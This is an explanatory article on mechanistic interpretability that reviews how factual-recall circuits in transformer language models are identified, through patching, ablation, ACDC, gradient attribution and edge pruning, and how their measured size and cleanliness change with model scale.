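# How the size and cleanliness of factual-recall circuits change with language model size

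## Circuits, factual recall and the question of scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such networks from their internal computations. They call the part of a model that carries out a particular behaviour a "circuit". Factual recall is a much-studied example of such a behaviour. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model continues with "Paris". That word isn't in the prompt, so it must come from what the model learned in training.

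Most of the detailed work on circuits concerns small and mid-sized models, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). The models people use every day are far larger, so it matters whether the circuit for a fact grows with the model and whether it stays clean enough to describe. The answers depend on what researchers count as part of a circuit and how they test it.

### From prompt to answer

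Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). Heads and MLP blocks are the model's components, the usual unit in which researchers count circuits. Every component computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after the last layer L as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

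$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ stands for the vectors of the original tokens, Attnₖ for the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLPₖ for the output of that layer's MLP block.

An MLP block works on each position in the prompt separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. For position t, a head computes a weight for every position t′ up to and including t by comparing a "query" vector q_t with a "key" vector k_t′. The weights are the softmax of q_t · k_t′ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The head then adds to position t a weighted sum of what it extracts from these positions.

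In the France example, the model's prediction comes from the residual stream at the last position, which is the word "is". A final step converts the vector there into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" has to get the highest score. At the start, that position holds only the vector for "is", which contains nothing about France. So at least one head has to bring information over from the position of "France", and some component has to supply the link from country to capital, before or after that transfer. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes the circuit roughly as processing at the subject's token, followed by heads that route the result to the end of the prompt.

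The residual stream is a sum, so each component's input includes the output of every component in earlier layers. Researchers represent this as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output is part of another's input. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a large model has far more of them than a small one. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and stresses that the result depends on the search method. Some researchers build the graph from finer nodes called features, which are directions in a model's internal values that each represent one concept, so a circuit's size in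 features can't be compared with another's size in attention heads.

### Patching and ablation

A head may attend strongly to "France" without the answer depending on it. To test for dependence, researchers intervene, most often by activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the clean run the model processes "The capital of France is" while the experimenter stores the output of every component. In the corrupted run it processes a prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as "The capital of Italy is". In the patched run the experimenter repeats one of the two prompts, overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the other run, and lets all later components compute as usual. The effect of a set of components S is the change in some score M, typically the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

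$$\text{effect}(S) = M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with } S \text{ replaced})$$

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components activation patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that track the prompt's language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the components that select which attribute to recall. Patching can't detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, so swapping France for Italy would miss a head that only makes capital cities more likely in general, even if the answer depends on it.

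Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient, depending on its direction. Copying corrupted values into the clean run tests necessity, since the model should stop answering "Paris" if the component is necessary. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why these tests can disagree. If component C needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still supplies the input. Transformers contain both arrangements. The second appears as self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, and it makes important components look dispensable.

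A positive sufficiency result also needs careful interpretation, because a late head's clean value already reflects the computation of every component before it in the clean run. Restoring that head alone may bring back "Paris" even though the full circuit has many other members.

Ablation is the broader practice of removing a component's output to see what fails, and it requires choosing a replacement. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that it can push the model far outside its normal range of operation. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation inserts its output on some other prompt, which amounts to patching corrupted values into the clean run. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that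 varies across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts ask for capitals, ablation removes the identity of the country but keeps the information that a city name comes next. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation inserts one average value, while resampling inserts values that real inputs produce and averages their effects.

These choices affect the size of a circuit. A head that only signals "a city comes next" can be part of the circuit for capitals under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, even though the model is the same.

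For a whole circuit, the necessity test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest, and the sufficiency test ablates the rest and leaves the circuit. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. A common form, which follows a recovery score that Barez and colleagues set out, is

$$F = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

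Suppose the full model scores "Paris" 6 points above "Rome" on the France prompt and 4 points below it on the Italy prompt. When the France prompt is run with everything outside the circuit held at its Italy values, "Paris" leads by 5. Faithfulness is then (5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.9. Barez and colleagues also define a ratio of circuit score to full score, which here gives 5/6, or about 0.83, so a reported percentage is hard to interpret without its formula. Faithfulness can exceed 1. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, kept only their circuit for a sentence-labelling task in a model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and on one set of prompts the preference for the right label was stronger than in the intact model. This can happen when components outside the circuit reduce the preference for the correct answer, because ablating them removes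 that effect. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### Size and cleanliness

The size of a circuit can be absolute (the number of components or edges in it) or relative (that number as a share of all those in the model), so any claim that circuits grow or shrink with scale is ambiguous unless the measure is given. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) illustrates the difference, though for induction (continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt) and not for factual recall. In Pythia, a family of open research models from 2023, the version with 410 million parameters used 11 of its 384 heads for induction, and the version with a billion parameters used 3 of 128. The absolute size fell by almost three quarters, but the relative size changed little, from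 2.9% to 2.3%, because the larger model has fewer heads. OLMo 1B, another open model with about a billion parameters, also used 3 heads, but out of 256, so its relative size was 1.2%, half that of the Pythia model.

Cleanliness has no agreed definition. Researchers call a circuit clean when it is easy to isolate and explain. This covers at least four properties, and a circuit can have some without the others.

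Concentration is how few components produce most of the effect. Venkatesh measures it by ablating attention heads, most important first, until 80% of task performance is gone. For factual recall on one set of facts, this took 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B and one head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model of similar size.

A circuit is separable if removing it spares the model's other behaviours. Barez and colleagues measure this as specificity, the effect of an ablation on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. A concentrated circuit is not necessarily separable. Venkatesh found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for recalling facts and the most important head for tracking who gave what to whom are both in the first layer, so an ablation there may well damage much besides factual recall.

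The third property, interpretable parts, requires that researchers can state what each component does and that the statement holds on new inputs. Gao and Gao partly achieved this with a short formula describing the attention of certain heads. It correctly predicted the heads' behaviour on a type of prompt they had not used to fit it, but failed on longer prompts. Some heads may have no single role to state. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that heads, like individual neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components.

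A circuit is stable if repeated searches and searches on other inputs find it again. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were and repeating each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare words worked on common ones and vice versa. This kind of instability reflects the search more than the model, so a difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

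### Two expectations about larger models

Many researchers expect a larger model to spread each task over more components. Venkatesh calls this the standard assumption but disputes it, arguing that the design of the attention heads matters more than the number of parameters. *Not All Attention Is Equal* states the expectation cautiously, suggesting that the link between heads and outputs "may become more diffuse" in larger models because a single output token depends on many heads across many layers.

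Gao and Gao's results give it some support, though they studied in-context learning, not factual recall. Their models had to assign arbitrary labels to sentences, given a few labelled examples in the prompt. They removed attention heads one at a time from four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and counted the heads whose removal weakened the correct answer through its effect on what they call reading, the retrieval of labels from the examples.

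| Qwen3 size | Heads tested | Reader heads | Share of heads tested | Largest reader's effect, as share of the model's preference for the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 288 | 70 | 24% | 22% |
| 1.7B | 288 | 48 | 17% | 18% |
| 4B | 640 | 89 | 14% | 18% |
| 8B | 640 | 103 | 16% | 15% |

The number of readers rose, though not steadily, and the largest head contributed a smaller share. But the readers made up a smaller fraction of the heads tested in the 8B model than in the 0.6B one, so the circuit shrank in relative terms. Gao and Gao attribute the spread across more heads to a limit on each head's output. In the 4B model, no single head adds more than about 0.2 units directly to an answer's score, so a lead of 1.3 units needs at least seven heads. Larger models favour the right label by a wider margin, and that margin grows faster than any one head's contribution.

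The rival expectation is that spare capacity lets a larger model do the same task more cleanly. It comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, whose views evhub (2019) describes in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Even stronger models, on this view, have crisper concepts. The evidence came from image recognition, where Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet.

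It is doubtful that the pattern carries over to text. In *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online discussion of the idea, Neel Nanda objects that tiny language models have turned out to be fairly easy to interpret and large ones harder, the opposite of what Olah saw in small image models. Olah replies that the curve is a vague intuition he drew for a talk in about 2017. He also lists other possible causes, including superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. A larger model might sometimes store fewer features this way, which would make its parts easier to interpret.

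The two expectations are partly about different properties. The expectation of spreading is about how concentrated a circuit is, while Olah's idea is about whether its parts are interpretable, and a model could use a hundred heads that each have one clear job. The expectations conflict more directly over superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the spare capacity may never appear, because ordinary text contains a long tail of useful concepts and the number of features a model has to encode grows with its capacity. The evidence for this is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks researchers train to extract features, need larger dictionaries of features for larger models, which fits the argument but does not measure the circuit for any particular fact.

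## How a component count is produced

Researchers count the components of comparable circuits in models of different sizes to find out whether circuits become more diffuse or more compact as models grow. The count depends on four choices: what to treat as one component, which ablation to use, how to search for the circuit, and when to stop searching. Any of these choices can change the count as much as switching to a different model can.

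### The unit

Some researchers count components and others count the edges between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores each component individually, while most automated searches score edges. One count does not convert into the other. Ten heads in ten different layers have 45 possible edges between them, and a circuit containing all ten may need only a few of those edges.

The number of edges available depends only on the architecture. Take a model with L layers and H attention heads per layer, so that each layer holds m = H + 1 components (the heads and one MLP block). In the Pythia models, the components of a layer work side by side and do not read each other's output. The graph also has a start node for the token vectors and an end node for the final scores. One edge runs straight from start to end. Each of the mL components has one edge from the start and one to the end,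 which adds 2mL edges. Every pair of different layers adds m² more, and there are L(L − 1)/2 such pairs:

$$E = 1 + 2mL + m^2\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

Pythia-70m has 6 layers with 8 heads each, so m is 9 and the total is 1 + 108 + 1,215 = 1,324 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the same figure.

GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tried out most circuit-finding methods, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its MLP blocks also read the heads of their own layer, which adds 144 edges to the formula's 11,467, for a total of 11,611. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, get 32,491 because they count three edges into each head instead of one: one for the query, one for the key and one for the "value", the information that the head passes on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*,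 also split the inputs this way. Their circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year has 68 edges, or 0.2% of the edges in their graph. With one edge per pair of components, the same circuit would have at most 68 of 11,611 edges, or 0.6%.

Heads also differ in size from model to model. In Pythia, a head's size is the width of the model's vectors divided by the number of heads in each layer. That gives 64 dimensions in Pythia-410m (1,024 ÷ 16) and 256 in Pythia-1b (2,048 ÷ 8). A circuit in Pythia-1b may therefore do as much computation as one with more heads in Pythia-410m.

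An edge can also matter at only one position in the prompt. In "The capital of France is", an early MLP block might contribute to the answer at "France" but not at "The". Most automated methods make a single decision about each edge for all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) showed in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* how this distorts the ranking of edges. A positive effect at one position can cancel a negative effect at another, leaving the edge with a total near zero, and an edge with slight effects everywhere can rank above one with a large effect at a single position.

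They measured the distortion in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas using a different subset of the prompts changed only 3.9%. On the task about years, circuits that distinguished positions were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

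Counting by position requires prompts whose tokens line up, which is awkward for facts because names of countries and people vary in token count. Haklay and colleagues solve this by labeling stretches of each prompt, such as "subject", and treating each stretch as one position.

### The ablation

The choice between zero and resample ablation can decide whether an edge counts as part of a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* demonstrates this in a tiny transformer with a known circuit. The Tracr compiler set the model's weights to run a simple program that outputs, at each position, the share of x's so far. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling therefore leaves the edge's information intact, and the edge drops out of the circuit. The edge stays in under zero ablation, which destroys that information.

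Conmy and colleagues searched this model using resample ablation but compared the results with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, so their algorithm appeared to miss part of the circuit. When the reference circuit was also based on resample ablation, three different search methods recovered it perfectly.

In a trained model, the choice of ablation also affects the faithfulness score. The researchers who first worked out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand used mean ablation of whole components and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, switching to resample ablation lowers the score, and ablating edges instead of components raises it, in one setting to a median well above 100%. Many researchers enlarge a circuit until it reaches a fixed score, so a test that gives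 higher scores leads them to report a smaller circuit.

### Testing edges one by one

Early researchers found circuits by patching components by hand and following the effects back from the output. Conmy and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It judges a circuit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

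$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the probability the model gives when only the circuit is intact. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. If the full model gives "Paris" 80% and the circuit gives it 50%, with the probabilities of all other tokens scaled up in proportion, the divergence is about 0.19.

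ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces what flows along an edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then checks how much the divergence has risen. Writing C for the edges that remain and e for the edge under test, ACDC deletes e permanently if

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{C \setminus e}) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{C}) < \tau$$

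where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. It then tests the next edge on the reduced graph.

Each test depends on earlier deletions, so the order of testing can affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC tends to delete whichever it tests first and keep the other. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, and in the IOI circuit it found them only at very small thresholds.

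The main drawback is computing time, since every edge needs its own run of the model. Pythia-410m has 61 times as many edges as Pythia-70m, and each run takes more computation because the model has about six times as many parameters. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed ACDC on GPT-2 small with 200 IOI prompts. It took a little over five hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and doubling the number of prompts roughly doubled the time. They judged that ACDC could not scale to models with billions of parameters. Faster software has since raised that limit somewhat. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though their full extraction took about 736 GPU-hours.

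### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. The model processes the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt once each. A backward pass, the calculation used in training to trace an error back through a network, then gives the gradient at the input of every component. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v \mathcal{L}$$

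where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v𝓛 is the rate at which the loss 𝓛 changes with the input of v. The loss is usually the model's preference for the right answer with its sign reversed. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the edge carried the corrupted value.

That estimate assumes a constant rate of change, which is often wrong. A model may be so sure of "Paris" that a small change to its internal values makes no difference, although a large one would. The gradient is then close to zero, and EAP gives an important edge a low score. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m points on the straight line between the token vectors of the corrupted prompt, x′, and those of the clean prompt, x:

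$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

They use m = 5, so EAP-IG takes up to about five times as long as EAP. Both take much less compute than ACDC. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), they reduce the number of passes from one proportional to the number of edges to a small constant. Each pass takes longer on a larger model, but the number of passes doesn't increase.

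The scores rank the edges, and the researcher then has to turn the ranking into a circuit. The simplest way is to keep the n edges with the highest absolute scores, but Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search gave more faithful circuits. They then deleted every component that had no incoming or no outgoing edges left, so the final number of edges could fall well below n. On a grammar task (completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is"), when n was 1,000, 916 edges remained with EAP-IG and 807 with EAP. When n was 100 or 200, no edges remained with EAP.

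One of their six tasks was factual recall, in which GPT-2 small had to complete 190 prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of" with answers such as "Albania". At every circuit size they tried, the EAP-IG circuit's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than the EAP circuit's. A researcher who required a fixed level of faithfulness could therefore report different circuit sizes for the same facts in the same model just by changing the gradient formula.

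It is unclear how reliable gradient estimates are in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits with equal numbers of edges in Pythia models above 160 million parameters. The EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99%. The researchers attribute EAP-IG's poor results to ranking edges independently, which can select edges that don't connect to one another. The failure may not extend to factual recall or to other ways of selecting edges from the scores, because the task was copying and EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods.

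### Learning which edges to keep

A different approach trains the choice of edges directly. In Bhaskar and colleagues' version, called Edge Pruning, each edge from u to v has an adjustable mask w_uv between 0 and 1, and component v receives a mixture of clean and corrupted values:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u} \left[\, w_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - w_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 ablates it. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target. After training, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. Because all the masks are trained together, the method can account for interactions between edges, unlike EAP, which scores each edge separately.

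Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method with ACDC and plain EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. They required all three methods to delete 96.6% of the edges, which left roughly 1,100.

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | not reported | not reported |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

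Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69. So at this size only the learned masks produced a usable circuit, although the other two methods could have done so with more edges. Edge Pruning takes hardly any longer with more prompts because the number of training steps was fixed.

The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the computer has to store every output separately instead of keeping one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not False and True". Out of 3,872,820 edges, they kept 1,041 when the prompt gave an instruction and 1,464 when it gave worked examples. In both cases, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the full model's.

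Masks can also apply to other units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes nodes at several levels of detail. DiscoGP, the method in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), jointly learns masks for individual weights and edges. It then deletes parts that no longer connect to the input or the output, which lowers the count without changing the circuit's predictions.

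### When to stop

A researcher can fix the size of the circuit and report its faithfulness, or fix the faithfulness and report the size. Keeping the top n edges, or training masks towards a target share, fixes the size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, fix the faithfulness by ranking edges with EAP-IG and looking for the smallest circuit that reaches at least 80% of the full model's performance. They use a binary search over circuit size, starting from a range between one edge and 5% of all edges.

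Venkatesh also uses an 80% threshold, but stops counting heads once ablation has destroyed that much of the performance. This tests necessity, while Tigges and colleagues test sufficiency, so the two kinds of count are not comparable.

ACDC's threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total divergence, so it doesn't determine the final circuit's size or faithfulness. In Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a threshold of 0.000631 and ended with a divergence of 0.50, almost 800 times as large, because ACDC had deleted more than 78,000 edges.

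The count is also very sensitive to the threshold. The researchers tried 11 values from 0.01 to 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step up or down from the value they chose changed the size of the circuit by a factor of about 2 to 3, so the count was roughly inversely proportional to the threshold.

### Five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show how these choices affect a comparison across model sizes. Their task was copying, which involves no learned facts. In the table below, the number of edges kept is approximate because it is the total number of edges multiplied by the share that ACDC retained.

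| Model | Layers × heads | Edges in graph | Threshold τ | Share kept | Edges kept | Final KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 436 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 0.000631 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 0.000251 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 941 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 0.000631 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 0.50 |

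From the smallest model to the largest, the circuit's relative size falls about twelvefold while its absolute size rises about fivefold. Neither measure changes steadily with the number of parameters. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only an eighth as many edges, because it has fewer layers and fewer, wider heads. Its circuit is smaller than Pythia-410m's but makes up a larger share of the model. These figures come from one circuit per model, but the average shares over all 75 circuits in the study (30.9, 12.3, 4.4, 9.1 and 2.8%) follow the same pattern.

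However, the circuits in the two largest models reproduce the full model's predictions less closely, with the final divergence doubling from 0.24 to 0.50. Making them as faithful as the others would normally take more edges, so the table probably understates their size.

Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b are the easiest pair to compare because their computational graphs are identical. The larger model's circuit has 40% fewer edges, but its threshold was also one step looser, and one step is enough to shrink a circuit by half or more. The difference in thresholds could account for the entire gap, so the lower edge count is weak evidence that extra capacity makes a circuit more compact.

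It could also explain why the absolute counts rise and fall as models get larger. Suppose the middle threshold, 0.000631, had been used for every model, and one threshold step always changes the count by a factor of 2 to 3. The circuit in Pythia-410m would then have roughly 1,200 to 1,700 edges and the one in Pythia-1b roughly 1,900 to 2,800. The 410m count would no longer stand out above those of the larger models, and the 1b count would no longer fall below them. This calculation is rough, and it fails for Pythia-70m, where a threefold increase would include nearly the whole graph. Even a common threshold would not guarantee equal faithfulness, because small losses add up over more deletions in a larger graph.

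### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs the same unit, the same ablation and the same level of faithfulness in every model. The easiest way to match faithfulness is to find circuits of many sizes in each model, plot faithfulness against size, and read off the size at which each model reaches the same score. Choosing one threshold for each model does not make their faithfulness equal.

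The faithfulness test also has to use the same unit as the count. Many researchers select edges but then test a larger circuit, in which every component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so the accuracy attributed to a small number of selected edges can depend on a much larger set.

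The inputs have to match too. In Pythia-410m, the copying circuit for rare words kept 4.9% of the edges and the one for very common words kept 4.1%, a difference of more than 600 edges. Circuits for obscure and famous facts could differ in size in a similar way. The models also need to be able to do the task. Pythia-70m copied the right word in only 30 to 67% of cases, depending on how common the words were, while the larger models did so in at least 92.9%. A circuit that faithfully reproduces Pythia-70m's behavior therefore reproduces many of its errors, and its size is weak evidence of what successful copying requires.

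Researchers need to report a circuit's size both as an edge count and as a share of the model's graph, because either figure alone can mislead. By Conmy and colleagues' count, the IOI circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the model's graph. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuit for logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B, a model more than a hundred times larger, also has 1,041 edges, but they make up only 0.03% of that model's graph. The equal counts are a coincidence and aren't evidence about the effect of scale, since the tasks and methods differ.

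The search method should also stay the same, though this doesn't remove all bias. The size of a circuit that passes the test is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that would pass. On IOI in GPT-2 small, an ACDC circuit had 2.65 times as many edges as an equally faithful circuit found by Edge Pruning, so ACDC's count was far above the minimum. If a search method gets further from the minimum as the graph grows, circuits will appear to grow with scale even when the smallest faithful ones do not.

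## Factual-recall circuits worked out in single models

Researchers have worked out factual recall mainly by studying one or two models at a time, and their accounts agree in outline. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", MLP blocks in the early layers add facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Attention heads carry information about the relation, "in the country of", to the end of the prompt. Later heads attend from there to the name and add "Italy" to the prediction. The accounts differ widely in how many components they include, largely because each team counted something different.

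### Causal tracing

The evidence for the role of the MLP blocks goes back to causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022. They perturbed the input tokens so that the model no longer produced the answer, then restored internal values from the intact run and checked which ones brought the answer back. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes the result as subject enrichment, in which early MLP blocks look up, all at once, the facts the model has learned about the subject and store them at the subject's last token.

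Attention heads can't attend to later positions, so at "Colosseum" the model has no information about which fact the rest of the prompt will require. The MLP blocks therefore have to supply many facts, and some later component has to select one.

Because causal tracing tests sufficiency, it shows where the information is but not how many components put it there. Meng and colleagues also used the location to edit facts by changing the weights of MLP blocks, and later edited 10,000 facts this way. A successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact. According to Chughtai and colleagues, later work suggests that an edit may just introduce a "loud" new fact. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers changed facts by editing weights outside the supposed location.

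### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues traced how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They studied a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple").

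One experiment traced the flow of information by blocking attention between chosen positions. It set each head's comparison score for a position to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight there zero. The block covered all heads in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because information blocked in one layer could otherwise pass through the next. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

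To find out what information the vector at the subject's position holds by then, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to it and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was 4% when the same step was applied to the average of the subject's original token vectors in GPT-2. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention heads lowered it by less than 30%. This supports the conclusion from causal tracing that MLP blocks add most of the information about the subject.

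The last step is extraction. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention heads of at least one layer together wrote a vector at the last position whose top-scoring token was the model's final answer. MLP blocks did this for 31.3% of prompts. At the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among about 50,000 tokens, so the heads were doing more than passing on the most prominent fact about the subject.

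Geva and colleagues then looked for facts in the weights of the heads. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject to the answer, with the answer among the head's ten highest-scoring outputs. In GPT-2, 150 of the 1,200 heads held such mappings. That count includes every head that stored at least one answer in the sample, so more prompts could raise it, and a single fact may need far fewer heads. They do not report testing whether the 150 heads can produce the answers alone.

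How much factual recall relies on MLP blocks rather than attention heads may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that recall in Qwen-type models occurs more in attention than in MLP blocks. If this difference holds generally, comparing the number of heads in the circuits of a small GPT model and a larger Qwen model would reveal little about the effect of size.

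### Answers as sums

Chughtai and colleagues examined the extraction step head by head in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. They relied on direct logit attribution. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score depends linearly on the residual stream, so each head contributes a separate amount, which researchers can split further by position:

$$\text{contribution}_h(t) = \sum_{k} a_k\,(v_k \cdot u_t)$$

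Here a_k is the attention weight of head h on position k, v_k is what the head extracts from that position, and u_t is the vector that the model's final step uses to score token t.

They call a head a subject head if, on average, the subject's tokens account for more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer as the relation's tokens do. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and a mixed head falls in between. Subject heads promote facts about the subject, whatever relation the prompt contains. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote answers of the right type, such as many countries, whatever the subject is. MLP blocks at the last position do much the same. The model outputs the right answer because all these contributions promote it, even if most of them would not identify it alone.

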